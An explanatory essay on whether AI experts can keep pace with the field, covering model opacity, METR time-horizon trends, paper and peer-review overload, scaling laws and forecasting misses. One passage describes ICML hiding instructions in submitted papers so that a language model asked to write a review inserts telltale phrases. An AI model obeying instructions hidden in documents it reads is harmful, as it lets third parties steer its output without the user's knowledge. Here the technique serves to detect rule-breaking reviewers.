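# Whether experts can keep up with AI development, and what happens to their understanding as systems grow more complex

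## What it means for an expert to keep up

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Most of what is called artificial intelligence today comes from this method, including large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. An engineer who trains a language model decides how the training goes but finds out afterwards what the model can do, whereas an engineer who writes a payroll program decides what every part of it does. New language models arrive every few months, each with its own behaviour to study. Can experts keep up with them, and do they understand less of their systems as the systems grow?

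### How training produces behaviour

Before training starts, people choose the architecture, the data and the objective. The architecture is the layout of calculations that turns an input into an output, and the objective is a formula that scores how far the outputs are from the ones people want. The architecture contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which an optimisation procedure sets instead of a person. The weights start at arbitrary values. The procedure checks the outputs on a batch of examples, calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps until the score stops improving or the budget runs out. The finished network is the model.

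A toy case shows how a rule can get into a model although nobody stated it. Suppose a tomato grower wants to sort photographs into ripe and unripe, and describes each photograph by two measurements on a scale from −1 to 1: redness (r) and brightness (b). The model computes

score = w₁ × r + w₂ × b

and outputs "ripe" when the score is above zero. The grower has four labelled photographs to train it on. The ripe tomatoes have a redness of 0.6 and 0.4, the unripe ones −0.4 and −0.6. As it happens, the grower took the ripe pictures at noon (brightness 1) and the unripe ones at dusk (brightness −1). Both weights start at zero. One step of the textbook procedure for this kind of model, logistic regression with a step size of 1, moves w₁ to 0.25 and w₂ to 0.5, because brightness separates the two groups more sharply than redness does. Further steps keep the weight on brightness at least twice as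 large. Now the grower photographs a ripe tomato at dusk, with redness 0.6 and brightness −1. After that first step the score is 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35, and the model outputs "unripe".

The grower never wrote a rule about daylight and may not have noticed it. But with two weights, finding the problem takes a minute and fixing it takes another. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can point to the one that stands for brightness. Its first training objective is to predict the next fragment of a text. Later rounds use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and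 mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Neither objective specifies most of what the finished model does, such as translating Portuguese, for which no engineer wrote a module.

The builders of an AI system have complete access to it. They can print any weight and trace every multiplication that led to an answer, but they would still lack a description of what those multiplications do together. Researchers call this condition opacity.

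### How fast the models change

The usual reference for the pace is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In symbols, for a task that takes a person time t,

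probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where h is the time horizon and β fixes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

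*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, compared with about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

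The 89-day figure deserves some caution because a fair part of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR included. The older set of tasks gives 109 days for the same period. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The measurements are weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and it warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. In November, METR published results that included much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence that progress is fast and getting harder to measure.

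Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. METR's January table lists a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, so many of the doublings between them were relatively easy.

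In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that models can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. Using figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own internal work, he estimates that models complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI 80% of the time, less than a thirtieth of the length projected from METR's chart. (The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.) METR concedes much of this, acknowledging that its tasks are tidier than real work and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. But even if models can do less than METR's chart suggests, their abilities can still improve quickly. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents, AI systems that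 write and run code over many steps with little supervision, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Whichever chart is right, an expert who relied on what they knew about these systems in the spring would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert here is someone who researches, builds or evaluates machine learning systems for a living. The skilled professionals whom METR times on tasks have about five years of experience on average. They are experts at those tasks, but not necessarily on the models.

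Even within the narrower group, people see different things. A researcher studies methods and may never work with a frontier model's weights. A builder works on a particular system and sees its data, training runs and the company's internal test results. An evaluator tests a finished or nearly finished model, often on terms the company sets. An academic outside the companies has the published papers and whatever models the public can use. One person can hold several of these positions over a career, or two at once.

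An episode from November 2026 shows how much an expert's position matters. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic's staff had the evidence, and METR's evaluators saw it under an agreement that let the company redact what they published. Everyone else got METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an outside academic can read the conclusion but has little means of checking it.

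Access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that insiders can interpret it. In the same document, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

### Four senses of keeping up

"Keeping up" can mean at least four things, and arguments about it tend to slide from one to another.

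The most familiar way to keep up is **following the research**, which means knowing what others in the field have found soon enough to use it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had this in mind when he said, "As an expert, you no longer know what the state of the art is" (*What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, Popular Science, around 2023).

**Knowing what systems can do** is a separate matter. Experts can predict a model's capabilities before it is built or measure them afterwards, but measuring them well does not guarantee predicting them well. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and considers its software tasks among the hardest and best available. Yet she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month after she made them.

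**Explaining why a model behaves as it does** means knowing what in the input and the calculations led to a particular output, well enough to say what would have changed it. The explanation is complete for the tomato at dusk, since we know that raising the brightness flips the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this kind of explanation in large models by identifying the computations that the weights carry out.

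The last sense is **understanding the software built with and around the models**. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages the exchange between the model and those tools. The scaffold affects what the model achieves. When METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks in two testing frameworks, its time horizon was 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other. The estimates have wide margins, but the difference in o3's underlying task scores was statistically significant. Agents also write more and more of the surrounding code. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices. That figure can't be converted into lines of code, but it makes it doubtful that researchers read everything the agents write.

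An expert can be good at any one of these and poor at the others. An engineer planning a large training run may use a series of smaller runs to predict the big model's average error on new text quite accurately, yet be unable to explain why the finished model gave one user the wrong date for a battle. An average over billions of predictions can be steady even when the individual predictions are not. An interpretability researcher may spend a year on one circuit, a small part of a network that does an identifiable job, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. He may then be able to explain that circuit step by step but have missed last month's papers. An evaluator can measure a model's time horizon through the company's public interface without seeing the weights or training code. The engineer who maintains the program that runs the model for customers may know every line of it and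 still not know what the model will output, because the program is the same whichever weights it loads.

The tomato grower makes the point from the other end: a full explanation of the model, and not one paper read.

The four are not entirely separate, however. In its January revision, METR dropped 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could score well without doing the work. Measurement therefore already depends on understanding the software used to measure. A good explanation of a model would presumably also improve predictions about it, though how much is an open question.

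### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that no expert understands these systems. Adam Russell, who directs the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, came close to it on a panel in October 2025. *AI's Promise and Peril* (Gruet, 2025) quotes him as saying, "We are building technology we don't understand". On the same panel, his colleague Jonathan May warned against treating AI systems as if they were people and remarked that "it's a big matrix". Both can be right. The builders know that the model is a large array of numbers and how they multiply it, and if that counts as understanding, the strong claim is false. But nobody wrote those numbers, and the version worth testing is that no expert can explain why a frontier model behaves as it does across the range of things people use it for. Refuting that version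 would take only one researcher with such an explanation, but explaining a few circuits would not be enough.

The weak claim is that no expert keeps up in all four senses at once. Each expert could fall behind in a different sense, so the field as a whole might still have the knowledge that individual members lack. The weak claim could also be true but not very interesting, since no physician keeps up with all of medicine either, and what matters to a patient is whether someone they can reach knows the missing part. The strong claim implies the weak one, because explanation is one of the four senses, but the weak claim does not imply the strong one. Even if every researcher shared Yampolskiy's complaint about the flood of papers, someone might still be able to explain what a model does.

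## Following the research literature

Following the research in an area means knowing which results exist and which to trust, and the second takes much more work. A researcher can learn from an abstract, in a couple of minutes, that somebody claims to have halved the cost of training a model. To decide whether the claim holds, she has to go through the experiments and sometimes rerun them. She can therefore be up to date on what people claim while having little idea how much of it is true.

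### How much there is to read

Machine learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, without waiting for peer review. The physicist Contaldi (2026) studied how many papers arrive there each month. September 2026 set a record with 40,363 submissions across all fields. The machine learning category had 5,730 papers that month, including those listed mainly in another category. Contaldi directed an AI agent that collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft. arXiv publishes its monthly totals, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's work, but the paper's growth estimates do.

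| Category | Papers in September 2026 | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | Growth from January–September 2025 to the same months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 5,730 | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| Artificial intelligence | 6,008 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| Computation and language | 2,880 | 44.1% | 19.2% |
| All computer science | 19,618 | 24.2% | 33.0% |
| Mathematics | 8,203 | 7.3% | 43.6% |
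| Astrophysics | 2,321 | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| Quantitative biology | 249 | 13.9% | −3.4% |

A paper can count in several computer science rows, and the last three rows exclude papers also listed under computer science.

AI research and research outside computer science surged at different times. Until late 2025, AI research grew very fast while papers outside computer science grew by about 8% a year, close to the long-run rate. Growth outside computer science then accelerated sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released agents, models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. In mathematics, submissions in September 2026 were more than double those of a year earlier. The artificial intelligence and language categories show no such acceleration. The timing alone doesn't prove that agents caused the later surge, but the AI literature was clearly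 multiplying before agents could write much of it, so removing machine-written papers would not bring it back to a readable size.

On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. The limit may have little effect. In mathematics, where Contaldi looked at individual authors, about two thirds of the increase came from more people submitting, which a cap per person doesn't affect.

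The machine learning category took in about 191 papers a day in September. At ten minutes each, one day's papers would take about 32 hours to read. *AI Fatigue*, an opinion piece by a practitioner in Communications of the ACM, similarly estimates that reading for four hours a day in December 2024 would have covered 8% of the papers in AI-related categories.

But nobody works on all of machine learning. Suppose one paper in twenty matters to a particular researcher. She can skim the day's 191 titles in half an hour and read the nine or ten papers she picks out in another hour and a half, at ten minutes each. Plenty of researchers could keep that up, at least for a while, but they could not check what they read. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, allow two hours for a proper review of one paper. At that rate, the same nine or ten papers would take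 her about 19 hours.

AI professionals' accounts of their own experience are roughly in line with this. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with them, 30 from 2021 and 27 from 2023. Some participants felt they could keep pace with their own subfield, but found it much harder to follow several or to carry on when the methods changed fundamentally. A manager called Diana in the study said that "your skill set becomes antiquated overnight". Younger participants noticed the same pace but worried about it less.

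The study is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because the last interviews took place more than three years before arXiv's record month. The interviewers found participants through LinkedIn events, and only 16% gave their occupation as researcher. The one person named as keeping pace with his subfield works in AI policy. The interviews also record whether people felt up to date, and someone who has missed an important result may still feel up to date.

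### Deciding which results to trust

Researchers can't check everything they read, so they rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In machine learning, most peer review happens through large conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Three or more reviewers usually read and score each submission. An area chair, generally someone more senior, then weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR's program chairs distinguish between judging whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and judging whether the finding is new and important. They regard the first as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work, and the second as a matter of the community's taste.

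Far more papers now need those judgements. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* gives 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025, and Arbuzov and colleagues put the 2026 figure at 30,709. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML received 26,600 in 2026. For its 2026 conference, ICLR counted 19,525 submissions and 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. ICLR's fact sheet shows that submissions had grown by 68% in a year and the number of reviewers by 18%, but the organisers almost doubled the number of area chairs, from 823 to 1,634.

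ICLR 2027 may have drawn three times as many papers as ICLR 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing a report in Nature, expect the total to pass 60,000. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) gave the same number in an October post. The post included a screenshot of a claim that this was more than in all the conference's earlier years combined. Neither source gives an official count.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for several conferences on language technology, ran short of reviewers and area chairs within months. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose 62%, from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May. The number of reviewers rose 23%, but the number of area chairs only went from 1,415 to 1,424, so the average area chair had 12 papers to oversee in May, up from about 7 in January. Some of the rise in submissions may be seasonal, since the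 organisers ask authors to use the quieter cycles. The organisers responded by assigning more reviewing to authors with several submissions and by lowering the bar for who may review, and they conceded that the quality of reviews might suffer. They attributed the problem to too many papers from people acting in good faith.

Recruiting more reviewers isn't enough. The NeurIPS chairs explain that wider recruitment brings in less experienced reviewers, and that even experienced ones struggle with topics such as language models, where the community of experts is still forming. They also noticed that some reviewers raised a paper's score just to end a long exchange with its authors, then kept quiet or criticised the paper in private.

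Some reviewers have used a language model to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI-written text, scanned 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% of them as entirely AI-generated, according to daily.dev's *major ai conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by ai*, a summary of a Nature article. The company classified 1% of the submitted papers the same way and found that AI had written more than half of the text in 9%. Detectors make mistakes, and ICLR left area chairs to judge the reviews that two detectors had both flagged.

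ICML instead hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model include telltale phrases in its review. It had forbidden some reviewers to use AI and allowed others limited use. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that ICML caught about 2% of authors breaking the ban and rejected their papers. This is compatible with Pangram's 21%, because the conferences had different rules and the hidden instructions only catch people who give the paper to a model and leave the phrases in. An AI-written review might contain good advice, but readers trust an accepted paper partly because they think several researchers have examined it, and they can't tell when that hasn't happened.

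AI-written papers take up reviewers' time even when they are easy to reject. ICLR (2025) described possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper. Many submissions to ICLR 2026 cited publications that don't exist. The software that found these citations also raised false alarms, so at least three people looked at each suspicious paper. The program chairs write that AI systems now let people produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they can neither understand nor verify.

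Acceptance at a conference is only a rough guide to a paper's quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was by giving a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Both times, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three quarters of the first's choices, so review does better than chance. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simulation to these results, in which a paper in the top 0.5% is accepted 98% of the time, one between the top 10% and the top 25% is accepted 51% of the time, and one in the bottom half is accepted 5% of the time. The simulation ranks papers by what readers would broadly agree on, and that shared judgment could be wrong.

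The growth in submissions can't fully explain this inconsistency. NeurIPS was several times larger in 2021 than in 2014, yet its committees disagreed about as often. Reviewing may well have become less reliable since 2021, given what the chairs report, but neither experiment covers that period.

For 2027, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 per author. The cap will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. Researchers who have never published at a major conference in the field may also submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no such reviewer. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though the chairs say many were excellent.

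Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule for new authors and found that it saved only about 4% of reviewing hours, and that the most recent arrivals led 76% of the papers it blocked. However, they are arguing for a system of their own, and their model assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR's acceptance rates give some reason to doubt that assumption. The rule would also save more if papers without a reviewer have become much more common, as the chairs expected. Even so, it would have to block a very large share of 60,000 submissions to return the reviewing load to its 2026 level.

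### What overloaded readers do

Papers may also have become harder to read. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, scored the abstracts of NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. Their main measure was the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

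The average fell from about 24 to between 10 and 13 (the paper gives both figures). Language that oversells a result became about 50% more frequent between 2015 and 2024. However, when Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the readability of the same abstracts, the ratings stayed about level and rose slightly after 2022.

Acronyms are a better guide than the Flesch score to how hard papers are for experts to read. The Flesch score treats "regularisation" as difficult because it has six syllables, but machine learning researchers all know the word. Acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose from 0.33 per 100 words to 3.21, and about 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS papers appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79% across science. Experts can't have learned these rare acronyms in advance, because each one is used in only one paper or a handful.

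Readers who can't get through everything have to choose, and in their 2021 paper *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (also an author of the interview study) argued that in large fields this choice favours work that is already famous. In their account, when few papers come out, researchers can consider a new one on its merits, and an unusual idea can spread from reader to reader. When thousands come out at once, nobody has time to work out where an unfamiliar idea belongs, so readers favour papers they can quickly relate to well-known work, and authors learn to present their own papers as additions to it. New ideas also compete with so many others that few hold anyone's attention long enough to spread. Chu and Evans looked at citations across many fields and found, as they expected, that in larger fields the most-cited papers took a greater share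 of citations and were more likely to remain the most cited.

Machine learning meets some of these conditions. The field is huge, insider acronyms make an unfamiliar paper harder to place, and a reader who knows that acceptance is partly luck has good reason to judge a paper by its author's reputation instead.

But machine learning has shortcuts that many sciences lack. Researchers notice a method that clearly beats the others on a shared benchmark, even if nobody has worked out how it relates to the classic papers, and they can download the code and try it the same afternoon. Su and colleagues mention that some people in the field would even drop peer review and let readers decide, measuring interest by social media and by stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An idea that quickly proves useful can therefore displace an established one, even if everyone keeps citing the old paper out of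 habit.

The mechanism probably fits best where those shortcuts don't work. A small group with an unusual theory and no large model to demonstrate it depends on strangers taking the time to read its work carefully. Researchers could test the mechanism directly by checking whether the list of most-cited machine learning papers changes less from year to year as the field grows.

### Whether the field keeps pace when its members can't

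So far the reader has been one overloaded person. But the people who write papers also read them, so a field that gains authors gains readers. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, worked out how much of the growth in computer science papers comes from new authors. They divide each paper equally among its authors, so that each of four co-authors gets credit for a quarter of it. The number of papers in a year, P, is then exactly the number of authors, A, times the average credit per author, Q:

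P = A × Q

On a logarithmic scale, growth in papers (P) is growth in authors (A) plus growth in the average author's credit (Q), so we can calculate the share each contributes. Suppose 200 authors write 100 papers in one year, and some years later 820 authors write 400. There are 4.1 times as many authors and 4 times as many papers, so author growth accounts for log 4.1 ÷ log 4, or about 102%, of the growth in papers. The share is above 100% because the average author's credit fell slightly, from 0.5 papers to 0.49.

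The real figures are close to this example. Growth in the number of authors accounts for 102.7% of the increase in AI papers on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and 101.4% of the increase in ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025. If authors read as much as they used to, the average paper should have about as many readers as it did fifteen years ago. The field as a whole could then keep pace by dividing up the reading, though whether a group can know something that none of its members knows is a further question.

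Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, seem to contradict this with their finding that output per faculty member in AI had doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year. The difference arises mostly because they divide the number of papers by the number of professors, leaving out students and company researchers. A professor whose group has grown therefore looks more productive even if each member writes no more than before. Both findings can be true, and together they are bad news for reviewing, because there are many new authors and the senior people best placed to judge their work have more papers of their own to supervise.

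Li and colleagues found that most people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv had already published elsewhere. That doesn't make them qualified to judge a paper on language models, though, and the shortages at ICLR and ACL Rolling Review suggest that the number of qualified reviewers lags well behind the number of authors. The study's data also stop at 2025. If ICLR submissions really did triple in the following year, the number of researchers probably didn't triple with them.

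The volume of papers might not matter, because most can safely go unread. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, or 27% of submissions if withdrawn and early-rejected papers are counted, and the NeurIPS 2025 main track accepted 5,290. Reading both sets at ten minutes a paper would take 44 working weeks, but a researcher for whom one in twenty is relevant needs only about 90 hours a year. If the simulation is roughly right, she would miss very few of the top 3% of papers, but about a quarter of those between the top 3% and the top 10%. She would also get everything months late, when, according to Chen and colleagues, it is often out of date.

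This shortcut works worst for the systems that change fastest. Su and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek publish much of their research as reports without waiting for peer review. An expert can read all of these reports because there are so few. But when outsiders can't inspect the model a report describes, the experiments may have had no independent check, and she has to decide for herself how far to believe the company.

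## Predicting what the next systems will do

An expert who had read every paper and company report would know a great deal about existing models, but how well she could predict what the next one will do depends on what she is asked to predict. Companies can very accurately predict a model's training loss, which is its average error at guessing the next fragment of a text. Forecasters have several times misjudged benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low. Particular behaviours, such as whether a model will invent a refund policy when a customer asks for one, seem to be even harder to predict.

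### Scaling laws

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every fragment that could come next. Its loss at that point is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model hasn't seen.

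In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they reported that one short formula fitted the losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can guess every next word. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Formulas like this are power laws, because the loss falls with a fixed power of model size and data. AI researchers call them scaling laws.

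The formula gives these losses for three models, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before:

| Parameters | Fragments of training text | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 2.68 | 0.99 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |

Training computation grows roughly with N × D, so each row needs about a hundred times as much as the one above it and halves the part of the loss that training can remove. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023) that it had used a scaling law to predict the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

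But nobody can tell from the loss which abilities the model will have, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one fragment in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model went from failing at sums, with a loss of 5 on those fragments, to getting every one right, its average loss would fall by 0.00005. The gap between the last two rows of the table is about 5,000 times larger. An engineer could know that the big model's loss will be 1.94 without knowing whether it will be able to add.

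OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a subset of coding problems, but the GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, performance had been falling as models got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023 under the name "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, after which their scores rose steeply. They called an ability emergent if large models had it but small ones didn't, so extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied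 that the jump often came from how researchers scored the task.

If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer to a multiplication right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
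| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises in nearly equal steps, while the right column stays close to zero for the first three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 200 questions that gives credit only for complete answers, the first model would probably score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it can't multiply at all. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Performance jumped when the researchers scored whole answers and improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

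A model's underlying skill can improve steadily while its usefulness jumps, since nobody wants the answer to a multiplication problem with three wrong digits. Schaeffer and colleagues made a good case that many of the jumps were predictable in principle by tracking the right fine-grained measure on small models. Such tracking helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test, because there is no curve to extend. Even with a curve for digit accuracy, a forecaster still has to guess how quickly the next model will move along it.

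### Forecasting benchmark scores

Several groups have asked people to make that sort of guess in advance. In August 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a contest on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, and forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% when the contest opened. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the actual score was 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

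The forecasters had expected models to pass 50% on the MATH dataset in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. He thinks the median machine learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, though he had no registered predictions to check this. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

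Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made the forecasters look more certain than they were. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety placed 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years later. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on Lambada, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A forecaster who looked at the history of new benchmarks might therefore have allowed for a leap.

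A video benchmark improved somewhat faster than the forecasters predicted, but image classifiers got better at resisting deliberately misleading pictures somewhat more slowly than predicted. A year later, Steinhardt reversed his view of the experts after comparing several sets of forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), concluding that the AI experts had done pretty well.

The larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting competitions, 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. One was whether an AI system would by then have reached gold-medal standard at the International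 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems did in July 2025.

Surprise in bits is a convenient way to compare such misses:

surprise = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, two bits is the surprise of two heads in a row, and so on.

| Result | Experts' probability | Surprise | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise |
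|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| MMLU score | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

The Olympiad result was about as surprising to the experts as three or four heads in a row from coin flips, and to the superforecasters as five or six. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of forty events should expect about one of them to happen, so this miss alone doesn't show poor forecasting. The stronger evidence against the forecasters is that they were too low on all four results. However, the same improvements in language models lie behind all four, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The experts made a smaller mistake than the superforecasters, which suggests that knowing the field helped.

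The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, many of whom do not build or test models. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post noted that the problem set had only 15 questions. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous best models had each solved one and together had solved three. With so few questions, the jump in score may overstate how much progress was made.

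In April and May 2026, the panel estimated how far METR's time horizon would rise by the end of the year, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

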